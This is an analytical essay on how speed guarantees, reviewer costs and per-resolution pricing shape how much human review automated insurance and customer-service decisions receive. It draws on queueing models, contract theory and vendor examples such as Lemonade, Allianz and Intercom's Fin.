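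Some vendors aim for much shorter averages. Verifik's *Service Level Agreement (SLA)* sets objectives, rather than guarantees, of a three-second monthly average and a ten-second maximum for queries to government databases. Those queries don't need human review. If a buyer used the same numbers in a contract for automated decisions, and the software took one second per decision, the three-second average would allow ten-minute reviews in about 0.3% of cases, but the ten-second maximum would rule them out.

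### Waiting for a reviewer

Cases arrive unevenly, so some wait even when the reviewer has enough time in total. In the simplest model, one reviewer takes cases in the order they arrive. Arrivals are random, and review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few very long ones). If the reviewer can clear *μ* cases an hour and *λ* arrive, with *λ* below *μ*, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours.

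A reviewer who averages five minutes per case can clear 12 an hour. When 9.6 cases arrive each hour, she is busy 80% of the time, and the average case takes 25 minutes, including 20 minutes of waiting. When 11.4 arrive, she is busy 95% of the time, and the average case takes 100 minutes. A 19% increase in cases therefore makes decisions take four times as long. The 95th percentile in this model is about three times the average, so one case in twenty takes more than 75 minutes at the lower volume and more than five hours at the higher one.

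Suppose the contract requires 95% of these cases within one hour. The average must then be about 20 minutes, which means that the reviewer must be able to clear three more cases an hour than arrive. At 11.4 arrivals, the vendor could meet the target in any of these ways:

| Change | Average review | Cases reviewed per hour | Time within which 95% are decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 11.4 | 5 hours |
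| Add a second reviewer | 5 minutes | 11.4 | 19 minutes |
| Shorten reviews | 4 minutes 10 seconds | 11.4 | 1 hour |
| Send fewer cases to review | 5 minutes | 9 | 1 hour |

A second reviewer would add far more capacity than the target requires. Two reviewers could lengthen each review to about eight minutes and still be on time, but the vendor would pay two salaries instead of one. Cutting 50 seconds from each review would add nothing to the payroll, and the buyer would probably not notice. Sending fewer cases to review would also add nothing to the payroll, but the software alone would decide about one case in five.

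The problem is smaller for large teams than the model predicts. If 12 reviewers share one queue, each is busy 95% of the time, and reviews average five minutes, a case is finished on average about 12 minutes after it arrives, and 95% of cases are finished within about half an hour. To meet the one-hour target, the team needs roughly the same spare capacity as the single reviewer, about three cases an hour, but that is a quarter of the single reviewer's time and only 2% of the team's. Queues are therefore most likely to threaten review where few people are qualified to do it. A vendor with hundreds of general nurses and one stroke specialist would have long waits for the specialist.

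Uneven review times also lengthen the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, the average wait before a review starts is

*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average time per case

where *ρ* is the share of time the team is busy and *c*² measures how much the time per case varies. They compare work done by hand, which takes an hour per case with little variation, with checking AI drafts, which averages 51 minutes but varies much more, because 15% of the drafts have errors that slip through and come back as long repairs. With one case arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual work and 42 minutes for the AI-assisted work. Only above about 0.76 cases an hour does the AI-assisted team have the shorter wait. So a vendor could reduce average handle time and still keep people waiting longer.

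Bartolucci and Vivo also derive how a reviewer would minimize the total loss from delays and errors. She would check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds *θ*/(*κK*), where *θ* is the loss from delaying other cases while she checks, *κ* is how quickly checking finds errors, and *K* is the loss from an error she misses. A busier queue raises *θ*. In one of their calculations, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33% as riskier drafts became more common, so she passed more drafts unchecked when more of them were wrong.

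This result is theoretical, and real reviewers may behave differently. But it means reviewers can check too little without being lazy or misplacing their trust in the software. A penalty for late decisions would presumably raise *θ* further. If the vendor bears little of the loss from a wrongful denial, its *K* is low, even though the patient's loss may be large.

### Deadlines of several days

The strictest of these limits come from targets in seconds or minutes, but the stroke patient's insurer has 72 hours. In the same queueing model, a single reviewer has to be idle a quarter of the time to decide 95% of cases within one hour, but she can be busy more than 99% of the time if the deadline is 72 hours and the service runs around the clock. A long deadline therefore makes careful review cheaper, because the vendor pays for almost no idle time.

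Select Health seems to have had plenty of time for more review in 2025. It took 15 hours on average to decide an urgent request, and half of these decisions took four hours or less. Non-urgent decisions took one day on average, with a median that rounds to zero days. Even under the later federal limits of 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for non-urgent ones, another half hour of review would have made few decisions late if someone had been available to do it. These figures are turnaround times and do not show how long anyone spent on a file.

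When deadlines are long, the budget limits review time more than the deadline does. If a reviewer costs $45 an hour, a four-minute review costs $3 and a forty-minute review costs $30. A buyer that pays $10 a case cannot expect forty minutes of review for every patient, whether the deadline is an hour or a month away. A buyer that pays $50 can have it even under a fairly short deadline, because the vendor can afford to keep reviewers available. Review time therefore depends on both the deadline and the budget, unless the deadline is too short for a review at any budget.

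### Sending the right cases to people

A cap on reviews matters less if the software can identify which cases need human review. The best evidence that it can comes from breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and helped the radiologists interpret them.

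The AI-supported group needed 44.2% less reading work, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, without a significant increase in false positives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that 12% fewer cancers appeared between screenings in that group, though the difference was not statistically significant. The software gave advice as well as sorting the images, so the sorting may not explain all of the improvement. At least one radiologist also still read every image, so the trial is better evidence for varying the amount of review than for removing it from 95% of cases.

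Triage also depends on how busy the reviewers are. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate the optimal rule for sending a language model's answers to experts who work through a queue. The rule weighs the expected harm from a wrong answer against the expert's time and the delay to later cases. Because that delay depends on the backlog, a case that would go to an expert when the queue is short might not when it is long, and no case does when the queue is full. In their tests on medical exam questions, a rule that ignored the backlog performed worse whenever the experts could not keep up.

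That is sensible for the system as a whole but hard to justify to the patient who applied in the afternoon. Some designs go further and accept more mistakes when staff are short. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes software that passes a case to a person when it cannot narrow the possible answers to one. If too many cases would go to reviewers, the system raises the allowed error rate until fewer are sent.

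*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) puts the quality of review ahead of speed. It proposes that the institution cap total review time in each period, however many cases arrive, on the grounds that a bounded workload keeps review substantive. Cases beyond the cap have to wait, and the backlog stays bounded only if the institution also limits how many cases it admits. This would not work for insurance claims under a speed guarantee, because the insurer cannot turn claims away and the vendor cannot let them wait.

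Checking each case also becomes a waste of time once software makes few enough errors, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a formula for that threshold. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it adds 600 minutes of later work, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. But a vendor would have to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that its software's error rate was that low. The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted, so a vendor that ignores the patient's losses will stop checking at a higher error rate than one that includes them.

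### Stopping the clock

If the clock stops during human review, percentile and average targets no longer limit that review, provided the contract clearly defines when a review begins and ends. A ten-minute review then adds nothing to the average and doesn't make any case late, so the vendor could send every decision to a person and still meet a ten-second target.

It would still have to pay the reviewers, and 12 of them would still have at most 4.8 minutes per case. The patient also waits just as long for her answer, even though the vendor's report shows ten seconds.

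### Cheaper machines, same reviewers

The automated part of a decision is quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. The size of the fall depends on the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Roodman and Bye warn that such tests are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. Processing an insurance claim with a long medical record would also cost more than answering an exam question.

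Human checking has not become cheaper in the same way as automation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model on this difference in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, computing power drives down the cost of automating a task, but human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They predict that companies will increasingly find it profitable to use AI output that nobody has verified.

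The arithmetic partly supports them. Take the $3 review and suppose that the machine's cost per decision falls from 30 cents to $0.0004, as it did for the exam question. The review then rises from 91% of the total cost to 99.99%. Dropping it still saves the vendor $3, so cheaper AI has not increased the temptation in dollars. But a rival that employs no reviewers now has about one-7,500th of the vendor's costs, down from one-eleventh.

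Human review also takes up a larger share of the total time as machines get faster. Lijo calculates this for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, where an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. The older model GPT-5 produced its attempt in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviews every attempt, the process can be at most 3.6 times as fast as the expert working alone, or 3.7 times with an instant model. A vendor that promised to do such tasks ten times as fast, on average, would have about 40 minutes for each. Even if no attempt needed fixing, the vendor would have time to fully review only about a third of the attempts.

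## Why vendors and buyers put the clock first

A vendor can usually keep its speed guarantee and still review cases carefully if it hires enough reviewers. Whether it hires them depends on what they cost, what the vendor gains from speed and what it loses from errors. Two economic theories from the 1990s predict when a company in this position will let quality decline.

### Paying for one task out of two

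Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their time between tasks that an employer can measure and tasks it can't. Tying pay to a measured task makes people work harder at it but draws their attention away from their other tasks. If a factory pays by the piece and can't measure quality, its workers may make more pieces but at lower quality.

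Holmstrom and Milgrom's most useful example is home remodeling. Builders often finish late, which can be miserable for the family, yet remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can specify and check quality standards, whereas a homeowner can't measure a builder's attention to detail and would lose some of it by paying for speed. They concede that a more mundane reason may be that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void any deadline.

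Their model also gives a rule for how much to pay for speed. If the vendor is indifferent to risk, the rule amounts to

best reward for speed = value of the extra speed − value of the review it displaces

Suppose one more on-time decision is worth $5 to the buyer and takes two minutes of review away from other cases. If the buyer values each of those minutes at $2, it should pay $1 for the faster decision. If it values them at $3, it should pay nothing. But if the vendor speeds up by adding staff, without reducing review, the buyer should pay the full $5.

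In the extreme case, every minute spent on speed is taken from review, and the work is worthless without review. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract then pays a flat fee, with no reward for speed. Someone paid for results will divide her time between two tasks only if an extra minute earns her the same on either. Review isn't measured, so an extra minute on it earns nothing, and an extra minute on speed must earn nothing too. On a flat salary, she is still willing to do a certain amount of work and has no reason to ignore instructions about how to divide her time.

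On this theory, buyers who can't check decisions should be wary of speed guarantees, yet such guarantees are surprisingly common. Buyers may believe that their audits measure accuracy well enough. They may also place little value on review, because wrongful denials mostly hurt patients and the formula counts only what review is worth to the buyer.

The theory also fits some contracts badly. It assumes that pay rises steadily with measured performance, but a service credit usually depends on a threshold. A vendor that is comfortably meeting its target earns nothing more by hurrying, so a guarantee draws effort away from review mainly when the vendor is close to missing its target.

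Speed and quality can also coexist when the buyer measures both. PEBP, Nevada's public employee plan, sets a 97% target for both the speed and the accuracy of re-pricing, the step that adjusts a claim to the network's negotiated rates. Its administrator met both targets in all six quarters from the start of fiscal 2024. But re-pricing has a correct answer that an auditor can look up, which is often not true of deciding whether a patient needs inpatient rehabilitation.

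### Savings that break no promise

A vendor may cut review even if its contract contains no speed guarantee. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should hire a contractor to run a service such as a prison. No contract can cover everything, so the contractor can find savings that lower quality without breaching it, such as hiring fewer or cheaper guards. If *e* is the effort it puts into cutting costs, in dollars, *c* is the resulting saving and *b* is the quality lost, then

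- the contractor stops when *c*′(*e*) = 1
- the best stopping point for society is *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1

The prime marks denote the effect of one more dollar of effort. The contractor leaves *b* out of its calculation, so it cuts too much.

In the model, contractors always have lower costs than a public agency, but their quality can be lower or higher. A contractor with an idea for a better service can bargain with the government for half the gain, while a public employee may get less because the government can replace her and keep part of the benefit.

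Contracts for medical decisions leave plenty of room for such savings. In a tender for reviewing Medicaid patients' treatment requests, Indiana's social services agency, FSSA, asks for a vendor that makes "sound" decisions "on a case-by-case basis". Both sides may recognize a sound decision, but it would be hard to prove in court that four minutes of review was too little to reach one.

In the model, the government could prevent the worst cuts by running the service itself, because its employees need permission to change anything. In-house reviews would protect the stroke patient only if her insurer cared about the errors. An insurer that loses little from wrongful denials has the same reason as a vendor to shorten the reviews its own staff carry out.

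### The price of a minute

Suppose a vendor decides 20,000 cases a month and pays its reviewers $1 a minute. Cutting one minute from each review saves $20,000 a month. If the cut causes 200 more errors, the vendor still saves money unless each error costs it more than $100. If the contract also has a speed guarantee, and the shorter reviews let the vendor avoid a $10,000 service credit, the cut is worth $30,000 and the break-even cost per error rises to $150.

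These are averages over all 200 errors, including undiscovered ones. If only one in ten is discovered, each of those has to cost the vendor more than $1,000, or more than $1,500 with the credit.

In this example, the guarantee changes the vendor's decision only if an error costs it between $100 and $150 on average. If errors cost less, the vendor would cut the minute anyway, and if they cost more, it would keep it anyway. The change can be for the better. If late decisions really do $10,000 worth of harm, the vendor should take that into account. If they do much less, the credit can lead the vendor to make a cut that costs more than it saves, even if the vendor pays in full for every error.

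Real credits can be much smaller relative to the payroll. NDPERS puts $12,500 a year at risk for slow claims, or about $1,040 a month, which would raise the invented vendor's threshold from $100 to only about $105. The NDPERS accuracy guarantees total three times as much, but cutting the minute would save $240,000 a year in wages. At these amounts, neither kind of guarantee would influence the vendor much, and the length of reviews would depend mostly on the cost of labor.

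### From the sales pitch to the renewal

Buyers reward speed in other ways besides service credits, and it matters at every stage of procurement, starting with the sales pitch. Otera, an AI company, advertises its work for Allianz Partners, Allianz's travel and assistance business, in *Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift*. Its software agents "execute entire business processes without human intervention", although staff can trace and override any decision. Some customer service vendors go further and charge only for cases that no person had to handle.

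The buyer then issues a request for proposals. NDPERS lists each guarantee with its target and the dollars at risk, and the bidder marks it "Agree", "Does Not Agree" or "N/A" and can ask for changes. A bidder can easily agree to a 14-day limit this way, but the claims guarantees have no place for it to offer to spend ten minutes on every denial. The item with the first-call target for member inquiries has "Accuracy" in its title but does not require the answers to be right.

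Vendors and buyers put speed first partly because it is easy to measure. Software records when each case arrives and closes, but to measure accuracy somebody has to decide a sample of cases again. NDPERS bases its main accuracy figure on a quarterly internal audit. Some buyers pay for an outside check. For example, a tender on BidNet Direct, a procurement website, seeks an auditor to re-decide a sample of a health plan's claims at least once a year and report three kinds of accuracy as well as turnaround time. This is good practice, but the tender allows the sample a margin of error of three percentage points. The 200 extra errors in the example are only one percentage point of 20,000 decisions, so a sample that just met the standard could easily miss them.

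Detecting the added errors reliably would be expensive. If the error rate rose from 2% to 3%, an auditor would need to re-decide about 3,800 cases before the cut and 3,800 after it to have an 80% chance of confirming the rise. At forty minutes a case and $1 a minute, each round would cost about $152,000. The two rounds would cost more than the vendor saves in a year by cutting the minute of review time.

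Next, the buyer scores the bids. The Ohio Department of Medicaid's *Clinical Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Program* (2022), a tender to hire a vendor that reviews hospital care and treatment requests, awards points for experience and price. In a competition like this, a bidder that plans an extra minute of review has to add about $1 per case to its price, and it loses points for that unless the buyer also awards points for careful review.

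Ohio's tender ranks speed below the contract's main purpose, which is to measurably reduce inappropriate care and recover money already paid for it. A vendor under those terms could look successful by denying too much, and Medicare's WISeR model gives vendors a stronger incentive to do this by tying their pay to the spending they prevent. But buyers can evidently include a second look at denials in a contract, since the Ohio Department of Medicaid also wanted its vendor to review, on request, the medical records behind treatment denials by the private plans that serve Medicaid patients.

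The last stage is renewal, which is probably worth more to the vendor than any service credit. Ohio's contract was to run until June 2025, with renewals possible until June 2031 if the vendor performed satisfactorily. Six more years of fees could far exceed a penalty of a few thousand dollars. An official judging the vendor's performance has a timeliness figure for every month, but may have only one audit a year and some complaints as evidence of its accuracy.

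### Claims paid in seconds

Property insurers advertise their speed. On December 23, 2016, a customer of the US insurer Lemonade filed a claim for a stolen coat that had cost $979. By Lemonade's account, its claims bot, AI Jim, took three seconds to check the policy, run 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approve the claim and tell the bank to transfer $729. Lemonade declared this a world record after Guinness told it that no standard existed for measuring claim speed. In 2023 it claimed a UK record of two seconds for a bicycle stolen in London (Claims Magazine, *New UK record?*, 2023).

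The three seconds are the latency for one claim, measured from the moment the customer pressed "Submit" to the approval and the instruction to the bank. They exclude the six minutes he spent entering the claim and the time the bank took. In its latest annual report, the company promises payment "in as little as two seconds", which is a best case and doesn't commit it to any particular speed.

Most claims were never that fast, though the automated share has grown. Before it went public, Lemonade reported that AI Jim could handle about a third of claims without human involvement. By the end of 2025, according to its annual report, Lemonade automated roughly 55% of claims. AI Jim sends human specialists the claims that it isn't authorized to settle or that raise concerns. Lemonade also reports that the cost of handling a pet insurance claim has fallen from $65 to $14.

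Lemonade automated using its own technology and its own insurance companies, so a speed guarantee from an outside vendor doesn't explain the automation. Lower costs and faster service for customers seem to have been reason enough. In 2016, Lemonade boasted that AI Jim cost "only a few pennies in electricity bills".

When an insurer pays a claim automatically, it bears the cost of any mistake. Fraud experts made this point in Insurance Post's *Lemonade's three-second claim settlement raises fraud concerns, experts say*. If the coat in that claim had never existed, Lemonade would have lost $729, so it had a good reason to get the decision right. It has less reason to catch a wrongful denial, because the customer bears that loss.

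Lemonade (2021) promised never to let AI "auto-reject claims", saying that AI is unpredictable and can be biased. But Mind Matters (2021), a news site critical of the company, quotes Lemonade as saying that AI Jim may still reject a claim "based on rules", because the company doesn't count fixed rules as AI. Software could therefore deny a claim without anyone reviewing it. That may be harmless if the policy has expired, but a customer who read only the promise would reasonably expect a person to make every denial.

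The German insurer Allianz advertises speed and human review together. Its Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025, handles claims for up to A$500 of food that spoiled during a power cut. Seven AI agents check the policy, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due, and then a person makes the payment decision. In Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, a manager says, "By design, payout decisions are never automated". The software prepares a claim for that person in less than five minutes, and the whole claim takes a day or a few hours, down from four days or more.

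Nemo shows that an insurer can cut most of the delay and keep a person in charge of the decision. The software needs only five minutes, so most of the remaining wait is presumably for the person or the bank. If Allianz wanted to advertise payment in seconds, it would have to remove the human decision.

Allianz has already removed that decision from another product. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. In Australia, experienced claims handlers look at potential rejections, and managers compare the software's recommendations with the actual outcomes. Allianz calls all of this "human-in-the-loop" oversight, which it defines as people monitoring the AI and being able to intervene, so a claim can qualify even if no person ever looks at it.

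### What holds vendors back

Bad publicity can be expensive, but a vendor that shortens its reviews from four minutes to three doesn't announce the change, and the policyholders may not know that the vendor exists. Lemonade, by contrast, made its 2021 promise after people on Twitter objected to the company's own post, which said that its AI picked up "non-verbal cues" in customers' claim videos. Within days it denied using emotion recognition, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2021) that "It was wrong of us to write that in the first place".

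Liability doesn't depend on publicity in the same way. In the invented example, a $500,000 judgment every 25 months would cost the vendor exactly what it saves by cutting the minute. Even that small a risk, a 1 in 5,000 chance of being sued for any one error, could keep the vendor from cutting it. It would not be enough if the contract capped the vendor's liability, or if most wrongful denials were too small for anyone to sue over.

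Customers can also leave. Hart and colleagues show that competition would remove the contractor's incentive to cut costs too much if customers could judge quality and choose among suppliers. They consider it plausible that customers can judge quality in schools, but probably not in health care. A renter whose claim for a coat goes badly can switch to another insurer next month, but a patient often has the insurer her employer chose, and that insurer chose the vendor.

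The buyer may also have its own reasons to want accurate decisions. NDPERS can charge its vendor up to $25,000 for poor results in a member satisfaction survey, twice the maximum penalty for slow claims. Members who were wrongly denied will presumably say so, but they are a small share of those surveyed, and members who were correctly denied may be just as unhappy. Buyers also lose money directly when claims are overpaid. Lemonade's summary of its business risks includes overpaid claims among the failures that faulty algorithms might cause. It does not include wrongful denials among them, though it lists the denial of claims as a separate risk.

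### Telling the causes apart

A four-minute review is therefore weak evidence about speed guarantees, because several causes could produce it. They differ in where and when they would make reviews shortest:

| Cause | Where reviews would be shortest |
|---|---|
| Speed guarantee | For buyers with strict targets, and when the vendor is close to missing one |
| Labor cost | Where reviewers are expensive, whatever the deadline |
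| Legal deadline | Close to the deadline, for every buyer the law covers |
| Savings from denials | On cases the software recommends denying |

The best comparison would be between buyers served by the same vendor. If the same nurses review the same kinds of request under a 24-hour guarantee for one insurer and without a guarantee for another, their wages and training can't explain a difference in handle time. Fees might still explain it, because a buyer that insists on speed may also pay less.

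Monthly targets offer another test. Suppose a vendor must decide 98% of its 20,000 monthly cases on time, which allows 400 late decisions. If it has been late on 390 by the 25th, it has a strong reason to hurry the remaining cases. If it has already been late on 600, it has lost the credit and has no reason to hurry until the next month. If reviews got shorter in the first situation and longer in the second, that would be good evidence that the guarantee was responsible, because labor costs are the same in both.

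Better still, a vendor could randomly assign a 24-hour limit to half of its cases and a 72-hour limit to the rest, then plant the same number of errors in each half. If reviewers missed more errors under the shorter limit, the limit would be the cause. If they missed the same number under both, the buyer could keep the faster service and check whether the vendor has too few reviewers.

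## Customer service: paying only when no person steps in

Some customer service contracts discourage human involvement more directly than a speed guarantee does. Under resolution-based pricing, a vendor charges for each case its AI system resolves, usually only if no person steps in. Extra staff can help a vendor meet a speed guarantee, but under this pricing the vendor usually loses the fee even if a person takes over within seconds.

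### Decisions, information and containment

Much of customer service involves no decision. When a customer asks where her parcel is, she only wants information, and hardly anyone would want a person to check the answer first. But a company makes a decision about her when it refuses a refund, closes her account, rejects her complaint or won't let her cancel a subscription.

In a chat window, answering a question can be hard to tell apart from refusing a request. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that broke after two months, and the software replies that the company accepts returns for 30 days. If she gives up, the company has in effect refused the refund, perhaps wrongly, since the kettle may still be under warranty. A supervisor who reviewed every refused refund might never find her case, because the records contain only a question and an answer.

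Containment is the share of contacts that never reach a person. It includes both customers who got what they needed and customers who gave up. The customer with the kettle is wrongly contained if a person would have given her the refund. A buyer that wants to pay only for solved problems has to tell these groups apart. Vendors mostly try to do this by looking at what the customer writes next, or whether she replies at all.

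### What the vendors charge for

Intercom's AI agent, Fin, answers customers by chat, email and phone. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves by chat or email, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Its rival Zendesk introduced new billing tiers in May 2026. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes fees for results that Sierra and the buyer agree on in advance. Decagon lets buyers pay either per resolution or per conversation, according to Jiang's *Pricing the AI Agent Economy* (2024).

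| Vendor | What the buyer pays for | If the customer goes silent after an answer | If the case goes to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | Each resolution or planned handoff | The buyer pays | Free, unless the buyer planned the handoff |
| Zendesk | Each "verified" resolution | The buyer pays if a language model judges the request resolved | Free |
| Sierra | Agreed outcomes, such as a resolved conversation | Depends on the agreed criteria | Free "in most cases" |
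| Decagon, per resolution | Each full resolution, at a higher rate | May count as a resolution | Free |
| Decagon, per conversation | Every conversation | The buyer pays | The buyer pays the same fee |

Fin's *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation AI Pricing* lists Salesforce at $2.00 per conversation and Zendesk at $1.50 to $2.00 per resolution. The Zendesk prices may be out of date, since Zendesk has replaced its price list with an allowance that buyers draw on.

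Sierra's list of outcomes includes "a saved cancellation", so Sierra earns a fee when a customer who wanted to leave stays. The customer may have accepted a good offer or given up trying to cancel. If a human agent stepped in and cancelled the subscription, Sierra would not earn the fee.

### How silence counts

If a customer replies "Ok thanks" to Fin, Intercom records a confirmed resolution. If she leaves after an answer without asking for more help, Intercom records an assumed resolution and charges the same amount. When Fin runs on another company's help desk software, it waits 24 hours before assuming a resolution. According to Intercom's guide, the buyer still pays $0.99 when a frustrated customer just leaves, unless Fin detects her frustration and passes her to a person.

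Some of the rules do protect the buyer. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer abandons the chat after Fin asks her a clarifying question, and it cancels the charge if she comes back to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. If she phones the buyer instead, the charge presumably stands.

Asking for a person normally cancels the fee too, but Sher describes an exception. A buyer can set Fin to collect more information before it transfers a customer who has asked for a person. If the customer then stops replying, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. A long questionnaire would therefore earn Intercom a fee for some of the customers who abandon it, and save the buyer the cost of helping them.

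Fin is less frank in its sales material, where it claims to count only resolutions "where the customer's issue was confirmed solved". That is hard to reconcile with counting assumed resolutions. On the same page, Fin sensibly advises buyers to ask every vendor whether a timeout or inactivity can trigger a charge, as it can with Fin.

Zendesk is stricter about customers who stop replying. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model assesses whether the conversation resolved the customer's request. If it didn't, Zendesk calls the conversation a "contained resolution" and charges nothing. This should identify some of the customers who gave up, but the transcript may not show whether a refund arrived or whether the kettle was under warranty. In a press release, Zendesk describes the model's assessment as independent confirmation, though Zendesk presumably chooses the model and earns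 more if it counts more conversations as resolved.

According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), its automated resolution rate now includes contained resolutions as well as verified ones. If 45 of 100 conversations pass the verification check, 15 fail it and 40 end some other way, the reported rate rises from 45% to 60% without any change in the service. The buyer doesn't pay for the extra 15, but a support manager whose bonus depended on that rate would benefit from them.

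Decagon's own staff are wary of paying per resolution. Jiang, its director of product, warns that an upset customer may leave and "that gets counted as a resolution". Decagon's *Resolution-based pricing* adds that some vendors may be inclined to push cases toward "resolved". Jiang reported in 2024 that most of Decagon's customers preferred to pay per conversation, partly to avoid arguing over what counts as a resolution. According to Quiq, a competitor, Decagon still offered both options in November 2026.

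### Who gains from containment

The vendor's fee is small compared with what the buyer saves. Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 contacts a month, pays $0.99 for each one the AI system resolves, and spends $8 on each one a person handles.

| | 60% resolved by AI | 70% resolved by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fees | $5,940 | $6,930 | +$990 |
| Cost of human staff | $32,000 | $24,000 | −$8,000 |
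| Retailer's total cost | $37,940 | $30,930 | −$7,010 |

The retailer gains about seven times as much as the vendor from the same change, and the vendor's $990 is revenue rather than profit. The retailer also decides how many people to employ and how easy it is to reach them. If customers struggle to get past the chatbot, the retailer's savings are a more likely explanation than the vendor's fee.

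The saving is real only if the extra 1,000 customers don't contact the retailer again. A customer who does, and reaches a person, still costs $8. A customer who gives up costs nothing to serve, so she looks the same as a satisfied one in the month's accounts. If each customer who gives up costs the retailer an average of $20 in lost business, the change still saves money as long as fewer than about 350 of the 1,000 give up. If a customer gives up on a $40 refund that the retailer owes her, the retailer also keeps the $40.

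Changing the pricing model would not remove this incentive. Fin's guide compares two monthly bills for a company with 50,000 conversations a month, 65% of which the AI resolves. The company would pay $32,175 at Fin's $0.99 per resolution, or $40,000 at a rival's $0.80 per conversation, a price Fin chose. The comparison leaves out the cost of the people who handle the other 17,500 conversations. At $6 per human contact, the figure Fin uses elsewhere in the guide, that cost is $105,000 under either model, over thirteen times the difference between the two bills.

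Under per-conversation pricing, the vendor earns the same fee whether or not a case is escalated, so it has no financial reason to avoid escalation. But the buyer then saves the full $8 by keeping a case away from staff, instead of $7.01, because it no longer pays an extra fee when staff aren't involved.

### Fin's paid handoffs

Intercom moved partway toward a neutral fee on March 12, 2026, when it changed Fin's billing unit from "resolutions" to "outcomes". A buyer can write a procedure for a certain kind of case and have it end with a handoff to a person. Intercom now charges $0.99 if Fin completes the procedure up to the handoff. Before the change, Intercom earned nothing from such a case.

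Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that buyers wanted a human agent to confirm the result when Fin handled subscription changes, billing problems and disputed transactions. Fin gathers the facts and may take some action before the agent confirms the result. Intercom says full automation "isn't always appropriate" for such problems. The old fee penalized the vendor whenever a buyer asked for human confirmation, in the cases where it matters most.

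Under the new fee, Intercom is paid the same whether Fin completes a case or hands it over as planned. The fee also makes human confirmation more expensive for the buyer. In the retailer's case, a planned handoff costs $8.99 instead of $8, so completing the case without a person now saves $8 instead of $7.01. The extra fee might be worth paying, since Fin's preparation only has to cut the human agent's work by about an eighth to cover it.

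Intercom still usually charges nothing for a handoff that the buyer did not plan in a procedure, whether the customer asks for a person or Fin follows a general escalation rule that the buyer has set for all conversations. Intercom calls these escalations a safety net. They happen when the customer or the software has detected a problem, so Intercom still loses its fee when escalation is most likely to be needed.

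Fin also offers a guarantee that favors automation. It advertises a $1 million payment to qualifying customers if its resolution rate, the share of conversations it resolves without human involvement, does not exceed 65%. Fin charges a fee for planned handoffs, but they do not count toward that rate. Its average rate across more than 7,000 customers is 67%. If the retailer with 10,000 contacts were at that average and sent 200 more to a person for approval, its rate would fall to 65% and miss the guaranteed level.

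### The vendors' case

Vendors have a good argument for payment by results. Under a flat fee per conversation, a vendor earns as much from a chatbot that resolves 40% of conversations as from one that resolves 90%. A vendor that earns nothing when a customer asks for a person has a strong reason to fix a chatbot that keeps repeating itself. Fin reports that its average resolution rate has been rising by about one percentage point a month.

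Vendors that sell software by the seat, with a license for each human agent, have a different conflict of interest. Sierra points out that these vendors lose revenue if their AI reduces the number of agents their customers need. They might therefore have a reason to keep people involved even where doing so adds nothing.

Customers also dislike waiting, and many of their requests need no judgment. Someone owed a refund would rather get it from software at midnight than from a person the next afternoon. Fin reports that it resolved 49% of contacts instantly at the clothing rental company Nuuly, with 95% customer satisfaction. Vendors choose which customers to advertise, but these figures are at least evidence that a company can automate about half its contacts without angering most of the people it surveys.

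If the software grants a customer the refund she asked for, her silence probably means that she is satisfied. Silence after a refusal is much weaker evidence of satisfaction, but Fin charges $0.99 in both cases. The fee rewards the absence of another request, which is easy to measure, and so may draw effort away from getting the answer right, as multitask theory predicts. A buyer can reduce the problem by reading the transcripts, which Fin makes available for every resolution it charges for.

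### When companies cut human support

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the most prominent example. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were done in under two minutes, down from eleven, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. If every conversation was nine minutes shorter, customers saved about 345,000 hours that month. The saving was probably smaller, because the assistant would have taken the easier cases.

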